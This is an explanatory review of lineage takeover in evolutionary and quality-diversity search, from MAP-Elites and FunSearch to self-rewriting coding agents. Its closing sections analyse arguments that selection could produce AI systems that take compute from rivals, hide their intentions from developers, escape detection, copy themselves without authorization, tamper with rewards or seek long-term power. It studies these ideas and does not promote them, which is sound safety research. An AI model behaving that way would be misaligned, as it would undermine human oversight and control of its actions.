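Suppose a grid sorts robots into six cells by weight (light or heavy) and height (short, medium or tall). The run starts with three random robots, the founders A, B and C. In the table, each robot's letter is the founder it descends from and its number is its speed.

| Step | Parent | Light: short, medium, tall | Heavy: short, medium, tall | Coverage | QD score | Surviving families |
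|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A5, –, B3 | C2, –, – | 3 of 6 | 10 | 3 |
| 1 | Short light | A5, A4, B3 | C2, –, – | 4 of 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | Medium light | A5, A4, A6 | C2, –, – | 4 of 6 | 17 | 2 |
| 3 | Tall light | A5, A4, A6 | C2, –, A3 | 5 of 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | Short light | A5, A4, A6 | A4, –, A3 | 5 of 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 5 | Short heavy | A5, A4, A6 | A4, A3, A3 | 6 of 6 | 25 | 1 |

Two of the three families die out even though coverage doubles and the QD score rises at every step. Once the grid has a tall, light robot, it always keeps one, but that robot doesn't have to descend from B. A family dies out when other families have produced a better robot for each of its cells.

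The algorithm picks parents evenly from the occupied cells, so a family's share of the next tests equals its share of those cells. After step 3, A's family holds four of the five occupied cells and has an 80 percent chance of supplying the next parent. A family that spreads early therefore gets more chances to take the remaining cells, even though the algorithm doesn't favour high scorers as parents.

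Drift works differently here than in the Wright-Fisher model. A newcomer must score higher than a cell's current holder to replace it, so robots with equal scores can't displace each other. If the scores are exact and no cell can improve, replacement stops, and the families still in the grid stay there permanently. Luck still affects which family reaches an empty cell or finds an improvement first.

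### Family trees from real archives

In an experiment by Mouret and Clune, small neural networks classified eight-pixel inputs by whether there was an object on both the left and the right. The descriptors were the network's total connection cost and its modularity, or how clearly it divided into separate clusters. Mouret and Clune picked four elites (holders of cells) at random from a final map and traced all four back to the same random network at the start.

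The run began with 20,000 random networks and a grid of at most 4,096 cells, so at least about 80 percent of the founders were lost at the first placement. The final grid had 262,144 cells. If ten equally large families had shared the filled cells, the chance that four random elites came from the same family would be 10 × (1/10)⁴, or one in a thousand. With two equal families, it would be 12.5 percent. One family therefore probably held a large part of the map, but four elites from one map are too few to tell whether it held all of it.

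Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the map, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. Over many generations, however, the four lineages passed through many distant regions. Mouret and Clune suggest that the method works well because a solution that is good in one cell can be a stepping stone to a better one elsewhere. The same process can also spread one family to cells far from its founder's.

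Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues recorded ancestries on a larger scale in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020). They evolved the bodies and controllers of robots built from up to 20 modules, using the numbers of movable and non-movable modules as descriptors. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and with NSGA-II, an algorithm that pursues several goals at once, here speed and variety of bodies. They ran each method 30 times, with 100,000 tests per run.

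For each robot in the final populations, Nordmoen and colleagues counted how many grid cells its ancestors had occupied. The ancestors of MAP-Elites robots had occupied the most cells. NSGA-II's final populations also contained many kinds of body, but each robot's ancestors were much less varied. Nordmoen and colleagues interpret this to mean that robots with different bodies share more of their ancestry under MAP-Elites. If so, the robots in the most varied archive also shared the most ancestry, but the study did not report how many founders still had descendants.

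The coverage and QD score of the ancestors also predicted the best speed in the population, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). This figure probably overstates the link, because both speed and the variety of ancestors tend to rise during a run. The model was worse at explaining the differences between the three methods, which were large for ancestry but smaller for speed.

Solutions in an archive may also have similar genomes. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that the elites probably lie in a small part of the space of possible genomes because high-performing solutions share many features. Shared descent could also produce this similarity, so similar genomes are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

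### Phylogenetic diversity as a predictor of success

Coverage, the number of surviving founders and phylogenetic diversity can all lead to different conclusions about the same archive. In the six-cell example, the final robots are on average 2.3 steps apart on the family tree. If the short light robot had instead been the parent of all five others, the average would be 1.7 steps, even though the grid would still hold the same robots, all from one founder's lineage.

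Hernandez and colleagues found ancestry to be the better predictor on a problem called the exploration diagnostic. A solution is a list of 50 numbers between 0 and 25. To score it, the computer finds the highest number and adds to it the numbers that follow, for as long as they keep falling. The shorter list 3, 9, 7, 4, 6 would score 9 + 7 + 4 = 20.

A solution whose highest number is in position 40 can use only the last 11 positions, so it cannot score more than 275 unless its starting point moves. One that starts at the front could reach nearly 1,250, even if it scores lower at first. Strong selection for the current score is therefore likely to eliminate the family that could eventually score higher.

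The team ran each selection method 50 times on this problem, with 500 members and 500,000 generations per run. They measured how much information past diversity gave about the current score beyond what the past score gave. Under the methods that maintain diversity, phylogenetic diversity still helped predict scores tens of thousands of generations later. It also predicted later behavioural diversity better than behavioural diversity predicted later phylogenetic diversity.

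The other four problems were counting odd numbers, computing logic functions, sorting numbers, and searching strings of bits in which each bit's effect depends on its neighbours. Runs on these problems lasted only 1,000 generations, which may partly explain the weaker results.

Under most of the methods, runs that ended with more phylogenetic diversity did not score significantly better than other runs using the same method. Under Eco-EA, which gives each subtask a limited resource, they scored worse, because populations lost phylogenetic diversity as they approached a good solution. In a pilot experiment, final diversity and score had a strong positive correlation under lexicase selection, but the correlation disappeared when the team repeated the experiment.

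Hernandez and colleagues did not test MAP-Elites, so their results don't show whether phylogenetic diversity predicts success in an archive. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (2022) later extended the set of diagnostic problems. It introduces eight, including tests of how well a method can cross regions of poor solutions. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) uses the family tree during the run to estimate, from the results of a program's relatives, how the program would do on tests it has not been run on.

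### When archives beat direct search

In Mouret and Clune's pixel experiment, MAP-Elites beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on coverage and on the average quality of its cells. It also found a better single network, although only the ordinary algorithm was designed to search for a single best network. The differences were highly significant across 20 runs per method.

In a second experiment, with simulated soft robots, MAP-Elites again covered far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly faster than the other methods' best. The solutions in its filled cells were also further from the best known solutions for those cells. Mouret and Clune attribute this to spreading the same number of tests over many more cells. They describe all these results as preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished.

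Nordmoen and colleagues found a clearer benefit when conditions changed. On flat ground, MAP-Elites produced the fastest robots. They then moved each method's final population to two obstacle courses and continued for another 50,000 tests. MAP-Elites again did best, but when the other two methods started from its archive, all three did about equally well. The advantage on the new courses therefore came from the variety already in the archive.

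Selection methods without an archive can also deal with deception. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) divided the reward in a maze by location, giving an agent a separate score for each part. With 16 or 64 of these scores, lexicase selection, which has no explicit mechanism for maintaining variety, outperformed MAP-Elites. However, the separate scores gave lexicase selection much of the location information that MAP-Elites gets from its descriptors.

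Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied a related idea to language models in *EvoPref*. They used NSGA-II to evolve small sets of extra weights for one base model, optimizing for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. With equal compute, the results covered 82.5 percent of the measured categories of human preference, compared with 70.0 percent for ORPO, a standard gradient-descent method. Overall quality was nearly the same, at 75.5 percent for EvoPref and 75.0 percent for ORPO.

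EvoPref provides limited evidence about quality-diversity archives. Its grid divides solutions by their three scores, so it stores different trade-offs between them rather than different behaviours. Parents come mainly from a separate population, and the archive only supplies partners for crossover. The comparison with ORPO therefore doesn't show how much the archive contributed. Archives of self-improving coding agents, by contrast, store earlier versions that can become parents again.

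### Poorly chosen descriptors

Pugh and colleagues tested how much the descriptors matter by evolving robots to drive through three mazes. One descriptor was the robot's end position. The other was the direction it mostly faced during each fifth of its run. With four directions and five periods, the second descriptor gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells.

In the easiest maze, a full grid of perfect solutions would have a QD score of 1,024,000. Most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs that used direction scored above 950,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs filled every cell, but many cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end, so full coverage does not guarantee good solutions.

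In the two harder mazes, every method that used direction as its only descriptor made less progress towards the goal than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. A robot can face every combination of directions without getting near the goal. End position worked much better, because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal. In the hardest maze, searching by end position even produced a better collection of direction patterns than searching by direction did. Using both descriptors generally gave the best collections across the three mazes.

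Pugh and colleagues also tried giving each cell a second slot, where a lower-scoring robot had a 30 percent chance of being saved. This keeps some lineages that MAP-Elites would discard. With end position as the descriptor, this version made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites in both of the harder mazes. With direction alone as the descriptor, it was the only method to solve the hardest maze, in 2 of 20 runs. Losing lineages can therefore hinder the search even when the grid keeps a wide range of behaviours.

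Each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells in a grid. With ten ranges each, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes grids as inefficient when there are many descriptors. For robots that handle objects, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) identifies the choice of descriptors, score and test of success as the main difficulty. An expert would normally make this choice, but the paper instead uses a procedure that samples many options.

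Basic MAP-Elites can also waste tests because it alters solutions in random directions. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a variant, CMA-ME, that uses earlier improvements to the archive to learn which directions to try.

### Which lineages last

Dominated Novelty Search, a method from 2025, needs descriptors but no grid. It keeps a fixed number of solutions, ranked by their average distance in behaviour from the three nearest solutions that score at least as well. A weak solution can therefore stay if the better ones behave differently, but it can be dropped in any later generation because the algorithm re-ranks the whole archive every time.

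Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, used this method to compare solutions that merely entered an archive with those that stayed for 1,000 generations. They measured the depth of each parent's lineage as the number of generations back to its founder. On all three tasks, with an archive of 1,024 solutions, the offspring of shallow lineages were more likely to enter than those of deep lineages, but less likely to last.

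Lineage depth was more strongly linked to offspring survival in larger archives, which replace their contents more slowly. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot and an archive of 4,096, a parent whose offspring lasted had a deeper lineage than a parent whose offspring did not about 70 percent of the time. Depth doesn't show how many founders still have descendants in the archive, since an archive full of deep lineages could descend from one founder or from hundreds.

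Calamita and colleagues then tested whether giving some parents more of the compute would help. They ranked the solutions by score and favoured those at the top:

| How much likelier the top solution is to be a parent than the bottom one | Effect on the QD score |
|---|---|
| About 7 times | About the same as choosing evenly |
| About 22,000 times, archive of 1,024 | 44 percent lower |
| About 22,000 times, archive of 4,096 | 64 percent lower |

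The strong preference concentrated the budget on a few leaders. This left the best score almost unchanged but reduced the archive's coverage from nearly 100 to 52 percent, even though the rule for keeping solutions still rewarded variety.

Choosing parents by the success of their offspring may work better. Nordmoen and colleagues had MAP-Elites favour parents whose offspring had often entered the archive. An earlier version without this preference had shown no measurable advantage over the other methods. But a new solution has no offspring to judge it by, so Calamita and colleagues also tried choosing parents by lineage depth. Favouring deep lineages, favouring shallow ones and choosing evenly all gave QD scores within the normal variation between runs.

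## Program search driven by language models

A random edit often breaks a program, so genetic programming tests a lot of code that doesn't work. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the new variants, because a model can generate sensible changes to an existing program. Selection works much as before, but the model's biases now affect every variant. A population can therefore converge on one idea even when its members come from different lineages.

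### How the loop works

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. The scorer is essential because language models sometimes write plausible code that is wrong. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's more general successor. A user supplies a starting program and a way to score it, and the system then repeats five steps:

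1. Pick a stored program as the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt, along with their scores and some instructions.
3. Have a language model write a change to the parent's code.
4. Run the changed program and score it.
5. Add it to the database from which later rounds pick their parents.

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and uses millions of suggestions from a language model. With stronger models and more informative prompts, AlphaEvolve can evolve files of hundreds of lines with only thousands of suggestions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969.

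Every program in such a run descends from the user's starting program, so a shared ancestor is not evidence of selection. The model may also take an idea from one of the inspirations and add it to the parent's code, so a child's best part can come from a program outside its recorded lineage. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes a database that tracks each program's parents and ancestry. That record would not show such borrowing unless it also listed the inspirations.

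### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve divide the budget

FunSearch uses an island model. To choose a parent, it first picks an island and then a program on that island, favoring high scorers. It periodically clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and refills them with programs from the other half.

This reseeding can spread one family quickly. Suppose that ten islands each hold a different family, and that each emptied island receives a program from a randomly chosen survivor. If one family always ranks above the others, the number of islands it holds grows on average as follows:

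1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 10.

One family takes over all ten islands in about four resets. Even if the rankings were pure noise, this would happen after about 11 resets on average. The islands therefore protect separate families mainly between resets, so the time between resets largely determines how long the variety lasts.

AlphaEvolve also saves compute by testing programs in stages. A new program faces the harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones, so weak programs use less compute than strong ones. AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that Novikov and colleagues give no further details.

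The program database in OpenEvolve, an open-source system, keeps lineages apart by normally adding a new program to its parent's island, where it competes for a cell in a grid of code features. DeepEvolve, also open source, keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default and copies the best ones to neighbouring islands every 25 rounds, according to *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025).

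DeepEvolve also shows the model five inspirations in every round, always including the best program so far. An idea from that program can therefore reach every island long before any of its descendants do.

Copying programs between islands, called migration, has the same advantages and drawbacks here as in older island models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared islands connected in a ring, fully connected islands and unconnected islands. Migration was crucial for the best results, but too much of it reduced variety and could make the results worse.

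### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had such agents rewrite their own code without changing the underlying model. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its own test results, chooses a feature to add and produces a changed version of itself. The new version enters the archive if it can still edit code.

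The archive never deletes an agent, so no branch can die out. Branches compete only for their share of the budget, meaning the chance to produce the next version. An agent's chance of being a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a rough illustration, suppose the system divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 30. The weaker agent is then three times as likely to be the next parent.

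After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software projects, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A version that always modified the latest working agent did worse on both, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

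Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. Always extending the highest-scoring agent would have abandoned this lineage at both points. Even with the archive, many later improvements built on a single agent, number 24.

Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents edit the code that chooses parents, so an agent could increase its share of the budget only through its results. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which agents can also change how they propose and apply improvements to themselves.

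### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score is a weak guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore rate each agent by the pooled results of its clade, which is the agent together with everything descended from it:

clade score = (tests passed by the whole clade) / (tests taken by the whole clade).

Suppose agent X passes 5 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 each, while agent Y passes 4 and its two children pass 6 and 7. X has the higher individual score, but Y has the higher clade score, 17/30 compared with 11/30.

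The algorithm draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent and extends the agent with the highest draw, which isn't always the one with the highest clade score. The more tests a clade has taken, the less random the draw. In a choice between X and Y alone, the algorithm would pick Y about 94 percent of the time. To reduce the randomness as the budget runs out, it multiplies the test counts by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With a tenth of the budget left, every test counts ten times, and the algorithm would pick Y almost every time.

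The rule therefore deliberately concentrates the budget on productive families, and does so more strongly towards the end. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier self-editing agent that Zhang and colleagues classify as hill-climbing, a search that builds on its best result so far. Each method could run 800 tests:

| Method | SWE-bench tasks solved (of 60) | CPU-hours | Polyglot accuracy | CPU-hours |
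|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 30 | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 32 | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 34 | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

This is some evidence that concentrating on promising lines is efficient, but the lead on SWE-bench is only two tasks, and some of the time saved comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel. The better evidence is that clade scores predicted how well an agent's later descendants would do. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to agents with more test results, the correlation on SWE-bench was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the measure used by the Darwin Gödel Machine. Without the weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

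*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. It also chooses agents by clade score (University of Cambridge, *who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026). Its agent passed 82.1 percent of new coding tasks, compared with 75.0 percent when the evaluator stayed fixed. A changing evaluator might also delay takeover, because a family that leads under one standard may fall behind under the next.

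### Collapse onto a few design principles

A search can narrow to one idea while it continues to produce new programs. In October 2026, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, tested how often this happens and how often it does harm. They define a principle as the design idea that a group of candidates shares. Their tasks came from three domains:

- designing molecules that score well on five properties at once;
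- choosing a few members of a network whose average state tracks that of the whole network;
- writing fast kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor.

To measure narrowing, they sorted the best candidates by principle and calculated an effective count. If a share p of the candidates uses each principle, the count is

exp(−Σ p ln p),

where the sum runs over all the principles. Two principles with 25 candidates each give an effective count of exactly 2. If one has 49 candidates and the other has 1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, the sum is 0.098, and the effective count is only about 1.1. The formula also works for lineages. When one family holds six of eight places and another holds two, the effective number of lineages is about 1.8.

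Ran and colleagues looked for three conditions in each run:

| Condition | Molecules | Network | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best result is well below a known good solution | Score below 4.3, against a reference of 4.699 | At least twice the reference error | At least twice as slow as an expert's kernel |
| Few principles remain | At most 3 effective core structures | At most about 32 effective network members | At most 2 effective methods |
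| Progress stops with at least 30% of the budget left | Later gains of at most 0.01 | Later error reduction of at most 1% | Later gains of at most 10% of the remaining gap |

A run that met all three conditions counted as strong support for collapse. A run with a large gap that met only one of the other two conditions usually counted as limited support. Of 161 assessable runs, 78.3 percent gave at least limited support and 55.3 percent strong support.

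The first condition matters because narrowing can be harmless. The searches also narrowed on two control tasks, which the 161 runs appear to leave out, but no run on either task met the test for harmful collapse. Average errors on the first task, a network of 62 dolphins, were within about 5 percent of the best possible result. On the second, a simple kernel, every run with the main optimization method produced a version more than twice as fast as the expert's.

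The percentages depend on the thresholds. With the main method, 49 of 82 assessable kernel runs met all three conditions. Requiring 50 percent of the budget to remain, instead of 30 percent, would reduce the count to 36. The reference solutions show only that better results were possible, because some were the best of 100 earlier runs.

### How code varies while one idea dominates

On one of the kernel tasks, a program can pad its data into a single large matrix multiplication, or split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. A search can produce dozens of kernels that differ in block size, layout and wording but all use the same method.

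Across the four main language models, the ten fastest kernels in a run had an average effective count of only 1.03 to 1.14 methods. With three of those models, the code remained quite varied. The average distance between two kernels was 0.55 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 means they contain the same short sequences of code and 1 means they share none.

The same thing happened with molecules. GPT-4o produced far more distinct molecules than newer models, but in all five of its runs the top ten shared a single core structure.

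As with quality-diversity archives, how varied a population appears depends on which features researchers measure. In one run of the PiEvo method, about 90 percent of the last 1,000 attempts followed a strategy based on large rings of atoms, although PiEvo's final sets had about 31 effective core structures on average.

New ideas often lose because their first versions perform poorly. Ran and colleagues found that a new kernel method received dozens more attempts if its first version beat the current leader, but only a handful if it started behind. The expert's method appeared as a new alternative 18 times. It started out slower than the leader in 16 of those cases, but later produced the fastest kernel of the run in 11 of the 18. The evidence is correlational, because the team did not force the searches to make more attempts at methods that started behind, but the pattern resembles the problem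 that NEAT addresses by protecting new network structures.

### Why adding variety helped only sometimes

Ran and colleagues also tried to keep the molecule searches broad from the start. They raised the model's temperature (the randomness of its output), had it propose some molecules without a parent, gave it web search, and combined several models. MCCE, in the last row, combines several models and trains one of them during the search.

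| Change | Average best score | Effective core structures at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.9 |
| Some proposals without a parent | 4.05 | 2.4 |
| Higher temperature | 4.09 | 1.8 |
| Web search | 4.11 | 4.7 |
| Two models | 4.17 | 1.3 |
| MCCE | 4.29 | 1.7 |

The rows do not all use the same models, so small differences mean little. Of the 65 runs with added variety, 73.8 percent still gave at least limited support for collapse, and 53.8 percent gave strong support. Only four scored above 4.6, close to the reference.

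More varied proposals don't help if selection discards them. The share of generated molecules that were distinct was more than twice as high in the two-model runs as in the ordinary runs, but the best molecules from the two-model runs were even more concentrated on one core structure.

Supplying a better idea also helped only some models. When the team described a principle behind the reference molecules after 40 percent of the budget had been used, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, matching the reference. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 3.975 to 4.485, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve. On kernels, a similar hint improved 13 of 41 runs, made 9 worse and left the rest about the same. A model may adopt a good method but still fail to write a fast version of it.

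### Dominant ideas and dominant lineages

Ran and colleagues measured ideas rather than ancestry, so their results don't show how often one lineage took over. Members of a single surviving lineage might use several different ideas, and many lineages might all use the same one.

A language model's tendency to solve a problem in one particular way can cause the second pattern, because the model may rewrite unrelated programs until they all work that way. In that case, no family has displaced another, and protecting separate lineages wouldn't restore the missing ideas.

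Ideas can also spread through a search's written notes. The main optimization method in the study keeps a short summary of past experience to guide later proposals. On a network of residents in a student hall, one summary contained the instruction "keep 143 fixed", meaning that every new set should include network member 143. A note like this can make families more alike without any copying between them.

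To separate these causes, researchers could start several independent runs from different programs with the same model, then repeat them with another model. If runs converge on the same idea only when they share a model, the model's tendencies are the likely cause. If each run converges on a different idea, early luck and selection within the run are more likely.

### Mixing different models

If one model's biases limit a search, a model with different biases may find some of the programs the first one misses. AlphaEvolve combined two models from the same family, but mainly to balance speed and quality. *DEI* tested models from different families in Core War, the game Kumar and colleagues had used for Digital Red Queen. It ran four searches in parallel, each with its own archive and model, and the searches shared their best programs after every round.

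The comparison kept the total number of calls to language models about equal. One search made 250 calls per round, while each of four parallel searches made 62. For the parallel searches, the results come from merging the four archives:

| Set-up | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

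Four searches using copies of one model covered no more behaviours than a single search, which suggests that the extra coverage came from differences between models. A program from a different model filled an empty cell in the receiving search's archive 42 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 35 percent for a program from another copy of the same model. Separate searches with the same model therefore often found the same behaviours.

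The evidence comes from one game and only a few runs. The ranking by QD score is also uncertain because a caption in *DEI* contradicts the table by giving the highest final score to the searches with the same model.

Mixing models seemed to work better in the Core War searches than in the molecule experiment, where the two-model runs ended with about one effective core structure. A likely reason is that the Core War searches used MAP-Elites archives, which protected unusual programs. But the tasks and models also differed, and no experiment has varied only the archive.

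### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Several agents can also appear better than one simply because they use more compute. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) evolved the prompts for a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, and compared the team with a single evolved agent that had the same total number of model calls during the search.

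The team succeeded on 76.9 percent of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent on 75.4 percent, a difference of two tasks. The team needed 1.8 times as many model calls per task. On a shopping test, the team scored lower than the single agent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The search left the evolved prompts for the planner and critic empty, so all the measurable improvement came from the executor. The three roles shared one small 7-billion-parameter model, which may have limited how much they could specialize. The result shows why a fair test of a population has to count every model call, but it doesn't show that keeping several lineages is wasteful, because the roles were partners in one team, not rival lineages.

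## Arguments for and against extending these results to learned agents

Takeovers by one lineage are common in bred populations, and in a few systems, such as Tierra, programs took processor time from their rivals. Some writers expect learned agents to do something similar. In its simplest form, their argument has three steps:

1. Selection favours whatever spreads.
2. Gaining resources helps things spread.
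3. Trained agents will therefore tend to gain resources.

Another argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on selection, is that resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to seek them. Writers often combine the two arguments, but the evidence from bred populations is relevant only to the argument from selection.

### Testing the selection argument

The first step is close to a definition. A trait becomes more common when the members that have it leave more copies than the rest. The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary theory, gives the change over one generation as

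change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z measures a member's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves and w̄ is the average of w. This version assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 agents take compute from others. If they leave an average of 1.5 copies each and the total stays at 100, the covariance between taking compute and number of copies is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and takers rise from 10 to 15 percent of the population. If copying depends only on a task score, and takers score the same as the others on average, the expected covariance is zero and the takers' share changes only by drift.

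Shared descent doesn't support the argument, because a founder's behaviors spread with its lineage even if those behaviors didn't help it spread. A takeover could therefore make resource-taking universal or eliminate it.

A lineage's share of the compute budget does little to support the second step, because the causation is mostly reversed. In population-based training, members with high scores are copied, and the copies receive more of the compute.

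Only seizure fits the second step well. Tierra's hyper-parasites left more offspring because they captured processors. The third step follows only if agents trained for other tasks differ in how many resources they take, and if taking resources earns them copies. Some tasks, such as StarCraft II, reward gathering resources, but ordinary reinforcement learning would then teach a single network to gather them without rival lineages.

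### Competition between AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) makes the strongest case for the selection argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The population he considers is all the AI systems that companies, armies and individuals build and use, rather than a training run.

Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, because developers make many different agents, base new ones on old ones and abandon those that do badly. A company that imitates a rival's successful product also passes on some of its features, so literal copying isn't necessary.

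In this version of the argument, an agent's resources could lead to more copies of it. An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its user, so more people adopt it, and the agent might also pressure people to keep using it. Hendrycks compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one that has become part of an organization's daily operations, and expects the embedded agent to last longer. Neither agent has to want to survive, because "selfish" here means only that an agent's behaviour helps it spread, often at the expense of others.

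The rules that developers set could matter in the same way. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break the law. If the first agent sometimes does better as a result, competing companies may prefer it.

Hendrycks supports this argument mainly with analogies to biology and business and with scenarios he labels hypothetical. The argument includes no measurements of whether agents with more resources leave more successors.

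### Who controls the copying

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs less aggressive by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

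They also note that developers borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money.

Breeding can fail if detection is poor. Suppose that agents which take compute would leave 1.5 times as many copies as the others, but developers find and delete a fraction c of them before they reproduce. Taking then spreads only if

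1.5 × (1 − c) > 1,

which means that developers catch fewer than a third of the takers. Now suppose there are two kinds of taker, and developers catch 50 percent of one kind and 20 percent of the other. The first kind leaves 0.75 times as many copies as an ordinary agent and dies out, while the second leaves 1.2 times as many and spreads. At that rate, it would grow from one agent in a thousand to half of the population in about 38 generations.

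An agent might also infer what its developers are selecting for and hide its intentions. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would need agents to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and responding. The two kinds of taker show that this is possible, but only if developers repeatedly fail to detect the same kind of taker.

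Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think current methods are approaching the ecosystem scenario, and give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that humans still choose the tests that decide which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduce. Boudry seems right about this system, since its agents could not edit the code that picks parents.

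The disagreement is harder to settle for models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues think that with so many separate users, the process resembles natural selection more than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different preferences also domesticated crops, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one direction.

Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that dog breeders judged outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That comparison is weaker for systems that can recognize what the breeder is testing.

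### Selection inside a single network

Ordinary gradient training updates a single network, so it has no rival lineages. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies the idea of selection to what happens inside such a network.

A network's decision-making can be divided into cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the network's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, so the patterns likely to persist are those that help cause their own strengthening.

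To predict whether a pattern in a learned agent will persist, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what it would make the agent do and how much that would increase the pattern's influence once the agent is in use. In an agent that learns to write code and is rewarded for passing tests, a pattern that makes the agent raise the reward recorded in a log file gains no influence if the training program uses a different record. Eurisko's H59 succeeded because it altered a list that the program used.

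Three kinds of motivation do equally well in the simplest version of the model:

| What drives the agent | Behaviour in training | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or influence itself | Earns as much reward as possible | Probably keeps following whatever earns reward or influence |
| A long-term goal that needs influence later | The same | Tries to gain long-term power |
| A patchwork of narrow habits that together earn full reward | The same | Depends on the habits; may resemble training |

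Training scores can't show which kind of motivation an agent has. The model predicts power-seeking most clearly for agents with long-term goals, because long-term power helps with almost any such goal.

According to a footnote, if gathering resources during a coding exercise leads to reward, training can strengthen that habit, but the habit has to combine with others to earn full reward. Long-term power is different because it results from having influence after training and does not cause reward.

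Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to produce perfectly selected motivations. Current language models behave much as their earlier training on text would suggest, and many never exploit flaws in their rewards because they never try the necessary actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of AI motivations. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another through something like human culture as their memory and communication improve.

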